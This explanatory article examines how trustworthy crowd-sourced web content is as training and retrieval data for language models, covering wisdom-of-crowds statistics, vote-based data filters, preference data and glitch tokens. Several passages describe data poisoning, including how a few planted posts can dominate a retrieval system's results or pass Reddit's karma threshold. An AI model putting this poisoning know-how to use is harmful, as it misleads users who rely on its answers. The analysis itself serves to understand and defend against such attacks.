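# How reliable crowd-sourced online content is as training and retrieval data for language models

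## When a crowd is reliable, and how language models use its posts

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and their answers draw partly on user-generated content (UGC), which is text that the public posts on platforms such as Reddit, Wikipedia, Quora or YouTube. Most contributors are unpaid, and on most platforms no editor checks a post before it appears.

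People usually justify trusting crowd-sourced content by citing the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the combined judgment of many people can be more accurate than most of their individual judgments. The finding is well supported, but it holds only under certain conditions. Some conditions are about the people, such as whether they know anything about the subject and whether they copy one another, and others are about how their judgments are combined. Online platforms often fail to meet the conditions about people, and language models combine posts in ways unlike any of the classic procedures.

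### Two routes from a post to an answer

If someone writes on a home-repair forum that vinegar takes rust off a cast-iron pan, that post can affect a chatbot's answers through pretraining, retrieval, or both.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The developer gathers these largely with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Filters then remove spam, near-duplicates and pages that look low in quality. One early test of quality was whether Reddit users had upvoted a link to the page. Software splits the remaining text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next one, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually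 followed becomes slightly more probable. The forum post about vinegar changes the weights slightly, as does everything else in the collection on rust and vinegar. The finished model has no record of which post supported which statement, and the post can keep affecting answers long after its author has deleted it.

Retrieval means fetching documents for the model when a user asks a question. The system turns the question into one or more search queries. For each query, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, usually with a snippet, a few lines of text, from each page. The system copies the top snippets, or longer passages from the top pages, into the model's input alongside the question. The model then writes its answer from that input, often with links. Retrieval does not change the model's weights. A post can affect answers on the day it is published, once the search engine has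 indexed it.

People who want to change a model's answers can place text in its training or retrieval data, which is called data poisoning. This is easiest in a data void, a question on which people have written so little that one page can supply the whole answer.

### An ox, a jury and four conditions

The best-known evidence for crowds comes from a livestock show in Plymouth. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) analysed the entry cards of a contest in which visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. He discarded 13 defective or illegible cards. The median of the other 787 guesses was 1,207 lb and the ox weighed 1,198 lb, an error of less than 1%. Individual guesses were less accurate. Half of them were more than 3.7% below the median or more than 2.4% above it.

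Those figures contain small errors. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found that the median guess was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb. The mean of all 787 guesses was also 1,197 lb. The mean was therefore more accurate than the median, which Galton preferred, but one contest is little evidence for which to use in general.

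The contest was also an unusually favourable setting. Galton remarked that the sixpenny fee deterred practical joking and that the prize gave everyone a reason to try. He thought the average competitor was about as well equipped to judge an ox as the average voter is to judge most political questions. Perry-Coste (1907) disagreed in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*. He suspected, though he offered no count, that the great majority of entrants were butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle and estimated the meat on living animals as part of their job. If he was right, the contest is evidence about crowds of practised judges and much weaker evidence about crowds of strangers.

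In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved what is now called Condorcet's jury theorem. It assumes that voters answer a yes/no question independently, each with the same probability p of being correct. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is correct rises toward certainty as the group grows.

In a blog post on majority votes, Cook works through an example with 10,000 people who are each right 51% of the time. On average, 5,100 of them answer correctly, with a standard deviation of about 50. The majority is wrong only when the count falls at least two standard deviations below its average, so the group is right about 98% of the time. For large N and p near one half, the probability of a correct majority is roughly the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds (1 − 2p)√N. By the same formula, if each person is right 49% of the time, the majority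 is right only about 2% of the time.

The journalist James Surowiecki popularised these ideas in his 2004 book *The Wisdom of Crowds*, which names four conditions for a wise crowd. Diversity means that each person has some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of known facts. Independence means that people do not base their opinions on the opinions of those around them. Decentralisation means that people can specialise and draw on local knowledge. Aggregation means that some mechanism turns private judgments into one collective decision.

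Galton's visitors came close to meeting all four conditions. A forum thread may well have diversity and local knowledge, but later contributors have usually read the earlier posts, and nothing in the thread combines their answers into one. The closest most forums come to aggregation is sorting comments by votes.

### What shared error does to large numbers

Averaging works because individual mistakes cancel when one person guesses too high and another too low. Correlated errors are mistakes that several sources share. They do not cancel, and adding more sources with the same mistake does not help.

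A short calculation shows how expensive this is. Let each of n sources have an error with variance σ², and let any two of those errors have correlation r. The average of all n sources then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m fully independent sources would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the number of independent sources that the n correlated ones are worth:

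m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 posts and a correlation of 0.1, m is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Adding more posts hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r. A million posts at the same correlation are still equivalent to about 10 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.01, the original 1,000 posts are equivalent to about 91.

At a correlation of 0.1, Cook's 10,000 voters are likewise equivalent to about 10 independent ones. By a rough calculation with his formula, their chance of a correct majority falls from 98% to between 52% and 53%, which is barely better than one voter's chance of being right.

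A reader of Cook's post gives an example from Székely's book on paradoxes in probability. Five jurors, who are right 95%, 95%, 90%, 90% and 80% of the time, judge independently and decide by majority vote, and the jury errs in 0.7% of cases. If the weakest juror instead always copies one of the two best, his own accuracy rises to 95%, but the jury's error rate rises to 1.2% because it now has only four independent opinions.

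Posts on the web can be correlated because posters have read the same news story, remember the same schoolbook error or paste from the same encyclopedia page. Counting posts gives their number, n, but not their correlation, r, so "thousands of people say so" is weaker evidence than it sounds.

The formula also assumes that the errors scatter around the truth. When everybody errs in the same direction, adding more people doesn't help. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) cites an example from fantasy football. Thousands of players predicted winners against a point spread, a handicap that made the favourite and the underdog equally likely to win. They picked the favourite in more than 90% of the games.

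### How many false reports a crowd can absorb

Crowd-sourced reports can include deliberate falsehoods as well as honest errors. Statisticians measure how well a method of combining reports resists falsehood by its breakdown point, the share of false reports it can tolerate before those reports can move the result by any amount.

If 999 of 1,000 people report the value 100 and one falsely reports a million, the mean is about 1,100. If that person reports a billion instead, the mean is about a million. A single false report can therefore move the mean by any amount, so the mean's breakdown point is effectively zero. The median is 100 in both cases. It stays there until half of the reports are false, at which point the people making them can move it to any value.

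In 1907, a week before his ox article, Francis Galton published a letter, "One Vote, One Value", about juries that must set damages and committees that must agree on a sum of money. Karl Pearson describes both cases in his biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, and in the chapter *Statistical Investigations* he quotes Galton's complaint that an average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness".

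Data from a later experiment show the same effect with little malice involved. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions. Combining the students' first answers, given before they saw anyone else's, produces these results:

| Question | True value | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants per square kilometre, Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 130 |
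| Length of the Swiss–Italian border (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 300 |
| Growth in Zurich's population, 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 10,000 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 170 |
| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 250 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 4,000 |

A few enormous guesses pull the mean far above the truth. The median is clearly closer on five of the six questions, and on the sixth both miss by about 60%. But the median is too low on all six, and by more than half on three of them. Using the median reduces the effect of a few extreme guesses, but doesn't correct for the tendency of most students to guess low.

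Some of the wild answers were jokes. Lorenz and colleagues removed four estimates as "fun moves", in which students who could see the group's average entered an incredibly large number to find out how far the average would jump. They did this in a laboratory, even though the researchers were paying them for accuracy. Web forums are usually free to join, so there is no entry fee to deter jokers.

The median is guaranteed only to stay within the range of the honest reports. That is useful for estimating a weight in pounds, but the limit matters for written answers. When honest people disagree on a yes/no question, the range already includes both answers, so the guarantee excludes neither. Cook's voters split on average 5,100 to 4,900, so 200 extra people who agree to vote the wrong way would erase the expected lead, while making up only 2% of all voters. Robust voting rules, which some researchers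 have proposed as defences for retrieval systems, work best when the honest majority is large.

### When people can see earlier answers

Independence is the condition that websites most clearly violate, because they show users what others have already said and how they voted. Several experiments have measured the effects.

Lorenz and colleagues ran their experiment in twelve sessions of twelve students each. Every student answered each question five times in a row, and earned money for estimates within 10%, 20% or 40% of the truth. For two questions, the students did not see each other's answers. For another two they saw the group's average after each round, and for the last two they saw every individual estimate.

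When students could see other answers, their estimates became more similar. The group's collective answer did not become significantly more accurate, although its error fell slightly. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of guesses, so someone consulting the group would have found close agreement around a wrong number. At the same time, the students grew more confident. Outsiders usually take agreement and confidence as signs that a group knows its subject, but here both increased with almost no gain in accuracy.

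Lorenz and colleagues explain the mechanism with the diversity prediction theorem. When errors are squared, the error of the group's average equals the average individual error minus the variance of the guesses. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their average individual error is 650 and the variance is 625, so the group's error is 25. If the person at 80 moves up to 125 after seeing the other guess, the variance falls to about 6 and the group's error rises to about 756. Convergence makes the group's average less accurate unless the average individual error falls by at least as much as the variance.

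Seeing other people's answers sometimes makes a crowd more accurate. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* treats the Zurich result as surprising, because Rowe, Wright and McColl had found in 2005 that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments improved accuracy over no feedback. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total and concluded that the structure of the network does not alone determine whether social influence helps. Much also depends on how the first, private estimates are distributed.

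Votes have a similar effect on what readers see. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on an unnamed news site that resembled Reddit. Over five months, they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. They randomly gave new comments one upvote, one downvote or, in a control group, no vote, so the planted votes carried no information about quality. The first person to see an upvoted comment was still 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see a control comment, as UPI (2013) reported, and by the end the upvoted comments had scores 25% higher on average.

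Some readers followed the planted downvotes and others corrected them, and the two reactions cancelled out in the final scores, according to Taylor's summary of the study, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013). He and his co-authors also found little sign that the planted votes had drawn in a different kind of voter, so at least part of the planted votes' effect came from people changing their opinion of the comment.

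Random upvotes had somewhat less effect on Reddit than on the earlier site, and random downvotes had somewhat more. Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, gave random votes to Reddit posts. One upvote raised the final score by 11.02% on average and made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000 or more. A downvote lowered the final score by 5.15%, and readers did not fully correct it. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), which reports random-vote experiments on 93,019 Reddit posts and 128,316 comments, notes that Reddit ranks items partly by score, whereas the earlier site ordered them by time alone. This difference may matter because a planted vote on Reddit changes both the score shown beside a post and the number of people who see it.

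These voting experiments measured popularity, and none checked whether the comments were true. Simoiu and colleagues did test accuracy, and on a much wider range of questions than anyone before them. They collected about 510,000 answers to 1,000 questions in 50 domains from 1,707 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The domains included country populations, dog breeds, retail prices and election outcomes. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular option for multiple-choice questions.

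When participants could not see one another's answers, the crowd had a modest advantage, ranking on average at the 66th percentile of individuals on numerical questions and at the 60th on multiple-choice ones. Over a whole domain of 20 questions, it ranked much higher, at the 86th and 87th percentiles, because people who did very well on one question often failed on the next, while the crowd was more consistent. The crowd gained less from the longer test in domains with real experts. Its rank rose only 13 percentile points for estimating countries' populations, where some participants consistently beat it, compared with 32 for guessing retail prices. When only a few people know the answer, taking the middle opinion discards some of their knowledge.

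Simoiu and colleagues then let other participants see earlier answers. Seeing the three most recent answers, or three from the most confident people, made no significant difference. Seeing the current consensus significantly lowered the crowd's rank, from 66 to 63 on numerical questions and from 60 to 57 on multiple-choice questions, where the share of correct crowd answers dropped from 72% to 67%. The numerical result is less clear than those ranks suggest, because the average relative error was slightly smaller with the consensus shown (0.19) than without it (0.22).

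The first three people to answer each question saw no one else's answers, so whether a crowd started well or badly was luck. After a bad start, crowds that saw recent or confident answers recovered, but crowds that saw the consensus did not. Simoiu and colleagues note that online rating sites resemble the consensus condition, and a forum that shows a running score next to each comment looks much like it too.

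### Most posts come from a few people

The theorems count each person once, but online a few people write most of the content. Jakob Nielsen, a web usability specialist, proposed a rule of thumb in 2006 that in most online communities 90% of users only read, 9% contribute a little and 1% account for almost all of the activity. The Pew Research Center found a milder but still steep imbalance on Twitter in 2019, where the most active tenth of American adult users had written 80% of the tweets by all American adult users.

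Suppose that 1,000 people post on a subject, each repeating one opinion, and that a tenth of them write 80% of the posts. An average over posts weights each person by how much they post, so the group is only as informative as a smaller group of equally active people. The size of that smaller group is one divided by the sum of the squares of each person's share of the posts. Here it is about 155, assuming that posts are split evenly within the busy tenth and within the rest. Any correlation between people's opinions reduces the number further.

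The busiest writers are not a random sample either. They may be enthusiasts who know more than anyone else, or people with a grievance or a product to sell. Simoiu and colleagues describe an experiment with 34 groups of 40 people. In some groups a few members held prominent positions, and accuracy depended entirely on how accurate those members were. In the others every member had equal influence, and the average opinion became more accurate after members communicated. An active minority can therefore make a forum more or less reliable than its membership as a whole, and the volume of the minority's posts does not show which.

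### Selecting passages is different from averaging opinions

Retrieval departs even further from the classic picture, because a retrieval system selects a few posts instead of averaging the whole crowd. For example, about 10,000 people might post honestly about a kitchen appliance, and a seller might add three posts praising it. When a user asks a chatbot whether to buy the appliance, the system fetches the five passages that best match the question. If the three planted posts are among them, they make up 60% of what the model receives, even though they are only 0.03% of what people have written about the appliance. The roughly 10,000 sincere posts left out of the search results have no influence through retrieval, no matter how closely they agree.

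The breakdown point still applies, but to the five retrieved passages. A median or majority over five reports can tolerate two false ones but fails at three. No rule for weighing the five can use posts that were not retrieved.

Search engines rank pages by relevance, which they judge from signals such as how closely a passage matches the wording or meaning of the query. Three planted posts among thousands can therefore reach the top results much more easily than they would in a random draw. A false passage can match the query perfectly, and someone writing to rank highly can repeat the likely question almost word for word and answer it in the next sentence, while a sincere owner may bury the useful remark in a long story about a new kitchen. Planting is even easier in a data void, where there may be fewer than five relevant pages and nothing to contradict the planted one. Snippets, which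 are only a few lines cut from a page, can also leave out the reply that corrected a post or the context that made it obviously a joke.

This arithmetic describes only the passages given to the model, which don't fully determine its answer. The model may give more weight to the two honest passages, rely on associations from pretraining, or produce an answer that notes the disagreement between sources, so how often planted passages change an answer has to be measured.

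Pretraining is closer to weighting by frequency. Suppose a phrase occurs 1,000 times in the collection, followed by one answer 900 times and by another 100 times. The training program penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If q is the probability of the more common answer, the total penalty is −900 log q − 100 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.9. Considered alone, the phrase therefore pushes the model towards reproducing the proportions in its data, and a claim that appears in many documents has more influence than one that appears in few. Three planted posts alongside 10,000 sincere ones on the same point would ordinarily have very little effect through this mechanism.

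This tally differs from a vote because it counts texts rather than people. Someone who writes 500 posts counts many times, and someone who knows the answer but never posts it isn't counted. The developer decides which sites to include, how often to repeat them during training and which copies to delete as duplicates, and later stages of training shift the model's answers again. The proportions also depend on the wording. Thousands of documents contribute to the prediction for a common question, but the collection may contain only a handful for a rare name or an unusual phrase, and the people who wrote them then supply nearly everything the prediction is based on.

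## Upvotes as a quality filter for training data

Nobody can read the billions of pages that a crawler collects, so developers need another way to separate useful pages from spam and gibberish. For GPT-2, its 2019 language model, OpenAI relied on votes that Reddit users had already cast on links.

### WebText and the three-karma threshold

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of web pages that Radford, Wu and colleagues describe in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They first tried Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but found that many of its documents were mostly unintelligible. Checking pages by hand would have cost too much, so they collected pages that Reddit posts linked to, and kept a link only if it had received at least 3 karma, the points that Reddit users award by voting. They treated this threshold as a rough sign that other users had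 found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny", a description that doesn't mention accuracy.

The rule produced 45 million links. The team extracted the text, removed duplicates and did some further cleaning, which left slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text. WebText has no links from after December 2017. It also has no Wikipedia pages, because many other datasets draw on Wikipedia and the overlap could have made test results harder to interpret.

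A few votes can lift a post over the threshold of 3. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) defines a Reddit score as upvotes minus downvotes, and Reddit starts each new post with one point from its author. If nobody downvotes the post, two other accounts can bring it to 3, or three if the author's own point doesn't count. Downvotes are a weak obstacle because the vast majority of votes on Reddit are upvotes, according to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, and the site discourages downvoting unless a post is spam, off-topic or otherwise improper. A polite, on-topic link to a page full of errors doesn't clearly fall under any of these. The threshold is also a fixed number rather than a share of voters, so it didn't become harder to reach as Reddit grew.

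OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it described in 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, partly on WebText2, the successor to WebText. WebText2 held 19 billion tokens, about 4% of the text available, but made up 22% of the training mix. The training run went through WebText2 about three times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

OpenAI did not release WebText, so other people rebuilt it. *Zero-shot Text Classification With Generative Language Models* (2019) uses one such copy, OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and gave more than 3 karma.

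GPT-2 set records on seven of eight standard tests of text prediction, but this doesn't show that filtering by votes helped. Radford and colleagues didn't report results for a comparable model trained on pages chosen without the karma rule, and GPT-2 was also far larger than its predecessor.

The big companies don't say what has replaced WebText. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) complain in *DataComp-LM* that details about training sets are becoming rare even for models that anyone can download, such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Outsiders learn about current practice mainly from projects that publish their data. Some of these projects still use Reddit votes, though less directly than OpenAI did.

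### Filters trained on well-rated answers

DataComp-LM is a testbed for comparing training sets. It supplies a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and a fixed training procedure, so differences between the finished models come from the choice of data. Li and colleagues used it to compare several kinds of filter. The best was a small classifier that learned to tell good pages from ordinary ones by their words and pairs of adjacent words.

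Li and colleagues trained the classifier on 400,000 examples, half of them ordinary web pages used as negative examples. Of the 200,000 positive examples, half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of largely machine-written instructions and answers. The rest came from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They joined each ELI5 question to its top-scoring answer, taking the longer one if two tied. They dropped the pair if the question had a negative score, the best answer scored below 5 or the thread had fewer than three comments. The classifier then scored every page in the pool, and they kept the top 10%.

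They also tried more traditional examples of good text. One set was OpenWebText2, a later public collection in the style of WebText, and another imitated the mix of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages that OpenAI had used for GPT-3's filter. The resulting models had about 7 billion weights each. The table gives their scores on CORE and MMLU. CORE is an average over 22 tasks, on which random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. MMLU is a set of four-option exam questions, on which guessing scores about 25.

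| Examples of good text | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Imitation of GPT-3's sources | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |

The last row comes from a separate comparison by Li and colleagues. Their filtered model has the same scores as the first row, so the settings appear to match. If they do, selecting pages that resemble Reddit-linked pages gave worse results than using no classifier, while selecting pages that resemble well-rated Reddit answers (and OpenHermes) gave better results. With a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, the best-scoring filter raised CORE from 39.7 to 44.1 and MMLU from 25.5 to 38.3.

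These gains are real, but they can't be clearly attributed to votes. Half of the positive examples came from outside Reddit, and the comparison doesn't test the two halves separately. It also doesn't include a classifier trained on ELI5 answers that readers had voted down. The benefit may come from the question-and-answer format, which resembles the tests, and the votes may have added little. Li and colleagues found that human judgments of quality had limited value for choosing training data. They also ranked sites by PageRank, another signal that depends on many people's choices, which measures how heavily other sites link to them. No fifth of the ranking produced a better model than a random sample did.

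A later study explains why such a filter can work without finding text like its examples. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained small models on data chosen by several classifiers, including one that used OpenHermes and ELI5. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' accuracy on school science questions, but beyond a certain point it made them worse at predicting the text used as the example of quality.

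The reason is that the classifier compares how common a kind of page is among the good examples (p) with how common it is in the ordinary crawl (q). An ideal classifier gives the score p/(p + q). A kind of page that makes up 2% of both collections scores 0.5. One that makes up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the crawl scores about 0.91, although it is half as common among the good examples. The filter therefore keeps pages unlike most of the crawl, which helps because much of the crawl is junk. Nait Saada and colleagues concluded that quality filters mostly work by removing bad text, and that the "quality" they capture is close to similarity of style or subject.

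A few dishonest votes on ELI5 can hardly change the filter, because each answer is only one of about 100,000 Reddit examples. But a false explanation on another website should score about as well as a true one written in the same clear style.

Developers still use ELI5. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, follows the DataComp-LM recipe and adds two collections of chatbot conversations to the positive examples. Its team sorted pages into 24 topics, with 20 quality levels in each, to choose how much to take from each of the 480 groups. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a filter whose sources of examples include ELI5, teaching materials, machine-written textbook passages and pages that a language model had rated highly.

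Some other filters use a language model's ratings instead of votes. A large model grades a sample of pages for educational value, usually from 0 to 5, and developers train a small classifier to imitate the grades. Li and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu, a dataset built this way, with their own. After 280 billion tokens, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3 on MMLU and a model trained on their dataset scored 50.8, although the two datasets also differ in other ways. Style remains a problem with machine grades. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its educational score enough to get it into the training data.

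### Votes as preference data

Developers have also used votes to teach models which of two answers people like better. These models, called preference models, give higher scores to text that people are expected to prefer. Developers can then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

Preference models need many pairs of texts with a label saying which is better, and paying people to label them is expensive. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes getting these labels from Reddit. For each post, the team took two chains of comments that were identical except for the last comment, and labelled the chain whose last comment had more upvotes as better. If the preference model gives the chain labelled better a score of a and the other a score of b, the usual training penalty is log(1 + e^(b − a)), which is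 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.05 when a is higher by 3. Training therefore pushes the model to give the chain with more upvotes a higher score. The labels don't record the margin, so a lead of one vote counts as much as a lead of a thousand.

The team used Reddit data only from subreddits they believed had the best data, and they mixed in pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and from Wikipedia's edit history. Training on this mix was only a first stage, before further training on data made for the purpose.

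Comparing comments under the same post removes some of the noise, because they respond to the same thing and have roughly the same audience, but earlier comments still have an advantage. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) examined mental health support forums on Reddit and found that earlier comments tended to receive more upvotes, although the earliest ones were of lower quality and some came from bots. Early comments are available for longer, so they would collect more votes even if readers chose at random. The study simulated random voting, with upvotes arriving evenly and landing on any comment then available, and found that early comments had a larger advantage in the real votes than in the simulation.

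A preference model trained on such pairs will sometimes learn that the hastier answer was better. Developers could reduce the problem by using only pairs in which the later comment has the higher score. They can't correct as easily for the influence of existing votes on later voters, which the planted-upvote experiment demonstrated.

### How a few usernames became tokens

Reddit's most active users have also accidentally affected OpenAI's models through the vocabulary, the list of tokens into which software splits text. OpenAI built this list with a method called byte-pair encoding and fixed it before training the model. The method starts with the 256 possible bytes, which can spell any text. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. In English text, "t" and "h" soon become "th", and "th" and "e" become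 "the". For GPT-2, the process continued until the vocabulary had 50,257 entries.

The procedure doesn't take into account who wrote the text or how many people did. Suppose that a sample contains the name Adinida 5,000 times, all in copies of one table. The first merges form fragments of everyday words. The most frequent remaining pair becomes rarer as merging continues, until a pair that occurs 5,000 times is next. The pieces of the name then join, one merge at a time, into a single token, just as they would if 5,000 people had each written the name once.

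Adinida, a username from the forum r/counting, is a real example. Members of the forum take turns posting the next whole number. In early 2023 the researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found strange entries in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. One was SolidGoldMagikarp, the username of a prolific counter. Their post *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces three more (Adinida, Smartstocks and davidjl123) to the Hall of Counters, a chart of r/counting's top contributors. The last of these appears in the vocabulary only as "davidjl".

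OpenAI's models behaved oddly when a prompt contained one of these names. A model asked to repeat SolidGoldMagikarp might answer "distribute", and in other cases it was evasive or insulting. In *Glitch Tokens*, Raemon and CronoDAS call any token that causes such anomalous output a glitch token.

The likely explanation is a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model. A model represents each token by a list of numbers, which start out random and become useful only if the token keeps turning up during training. If the developer builds the vocabulary from a sample that includes the counting chart, then trains on text that lacks most such pages, the token stays in the vocabulary with its numbers close to their random start. When the token later appears in an input, it is one the model was almost never trained on. An ordinary rare name doesn't cause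 this trouble, because the software splits it into familiar pieces.

Part of this account remains conjecture. It isn't certain how the chart got in, because OpenAI has not published the sample it used for the vocabulary, and WebText was supposed to consist of pages that Reddit posts linked to. *A new class of glitch tokens* describes a later search through OpenWebText that found a source for almost every token on Rumbelow and Watkins's list. The odd outputs were easy to observe at the time. They did little harm because very few people ask a chatbot about SolidGoldMagikarp, but they show how a handful of hobbyists could unintentionally affect a commercial product.

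### Spam inferred from a vocabulary

OpenAI introduced a much larger vocabulary with GPT-4o in 2024, and Chinese speakers soon noticed problems with its Chinese tokens. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) summarises a report by the journalist Zeyi Yang that spam, pornography and gambling had polluted these tokens. Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, took this as a sign that OpenAI might not have cleaned its Chinese data properly.

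In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted the polluted Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary and tried to infer from them what the training data contained. The vocabulary has more than 1,600 Chinese tokens of three or more characters, and a panel of six experts classed 773 of them (46.6%) as polluted. The definition was broad, covering anything undesirable, uncommon or useless, including phrases such as "watch online" and "free video". Gambling and adult content alone account for 678 tokens, about 41% of all the Chinese tokens of that length. The older vocabulary of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 contained no polluted tokens, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 contained 17 (0.17%).

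The polluted tokens cause measurable errors. GPT-4o correctly repeated 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens but only 54.2% of polluted ones, while GPT-4 Turbo, which uses the older vocabulary, repeated every token of both kinds correctly. Zhang and colleagues suspect a different cause from the one proposed for the r/counting names. They think the spam phrases were common in pretraining but absent from later stages, so the model links them mainly to one another and often answers one spam phrase with another. To check, they looked at a Chinese news page in mC4, a public dataset of web text in many languages. The article was normal, but spam filled the top and bottom of the page, and the name of one gambling game appeared 67 times, so a single page like this can add a lot to a frequency count.

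Zhang and colleagues used token positions in GPT-4o's vocabulary to estimate how much spam was in its training data. Byte-pair encoding adds frequent strings first, so a token's position is a clue to how often it occurred. They built vocabularies from public datasets, where they could count every token, and fitted a curve relating position to frequency. They then applied the curve to GPT-4o's vocabulary. Their main example was the Chinese name of a Japanese adult-film actress, at position 185,946, which they estimated made up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. On web pages that mention her, the name makes up about 0.017% of the text, by the paper's figures. Dividing the first number by the second gives their estimate that such pages made up 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data.

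They tested the method in two ways. On mC4, where they could check the true figure, they estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted. The true figure was 2.14%, so the estimate was about 46% too high. They also mixed pages about the actress into a public English dataset at a rate of 0.5% and built a new vocabulary from it. Her name was at position 181,497, close to its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and other rates gave clearly different positions.

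Even so, the 0.5% figure is an informed guess. OpenAI has not disclosed the data, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and the fitted curve didn't transfer equally well to every dataset. The true frequencies fell within the predicted range at least 96% of the time for three of the four datasets they tried, but only 60% to 69% of the time for the fourth, Dolma, when the curve came from another dataset. A deeper problem, suggested by the r/counting names, is that a vocabulary may contain strings that the model hardly saw in training. If so, spam in the vocabulary shows only that spam was in the sample used to build the vocabulary.

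Zhang and colleagues' claim that the actress's name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello" is weaker than it sounds, because the formula the paper cites for this comparison multiplies frequency by length. The two tokens sit at almost the same position in the vocabulary, so the fitted curve should give them almost the same frequency. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, so length alone would give a ratio of 2.5.

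### What a vote measures

People upvote a comment because it is correct, because they already agreed with it, because it made them laugh or because it was the first one they read. The score combines these votes without recording the reasons for them. None of the filters or datasets above came with a check of whether highly rated text was more often true.

Suppose readers are 1.2 times as likely to upvote an accurate comment as an inaccurate one, and they vote independently. Each upvote then multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by 1.2. Starting from even odds, three upvotes raise the odds to about 1.7 to 1, and reaching 10 to 1 takes 13 upvotes. If later voters follow earlier ones, reaching the same odds takes more upvotes. And if readers are more likely to upvote a good joke than a dull correct answer, each extra upvote for the joke is evidence against its accuracy.

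Systems that select content by score inherit the biases in those scores. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search tool, 10,000 questions three times each and compared the comments it quoted with the others in the same threads. The tool strongly favoured comments that were already prominent and that replied directly to the post. Comments in formal, instructional language were also more likely to be quoted, while accounts of personal experience were less likely. Goyal and colleagues warn against treating prominence as a sign of relevance or consensus.

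Votes are a better guide to truth when voters can check the claim. Someone who tries a suggested spreadsheet formula knows within a minute whether it works. Readers of ExplainLikeImFive often come for a simple account of something they don't understand, so many of them can tell whether an answer is clear but not whether it is right. A filter trained on the answers they upvote therefore selects mostly for clear explanation, which is useful to developers and may explain part of the benchmark gains.

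Votes are also more useful for rejecting junk than for choosing between two readable claims. A page of repeated gambling slogans would rarely earn three honest upvotes, so even WebText's low threshold probably removed a lot of spam. The threshold does little to exclude a well-written page that is wrong, and even less when someone profits from the error. A seller needed only two or three accounts to get a product page into WebText, and companies also buy votes, only some of which Reddit catches.

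## Small-language Wikipedias written by very few people

Almost anyone can change almost any Wikipedia page, and the site depends on other people to notice and correct mistakes. In a small language, very few people can do that. In at least two of Wikipedia's more than 340 language editions, Scots and Greenlandic, much of what looked like a community's work came from one person or from translation software.

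### Scots Wikipedia

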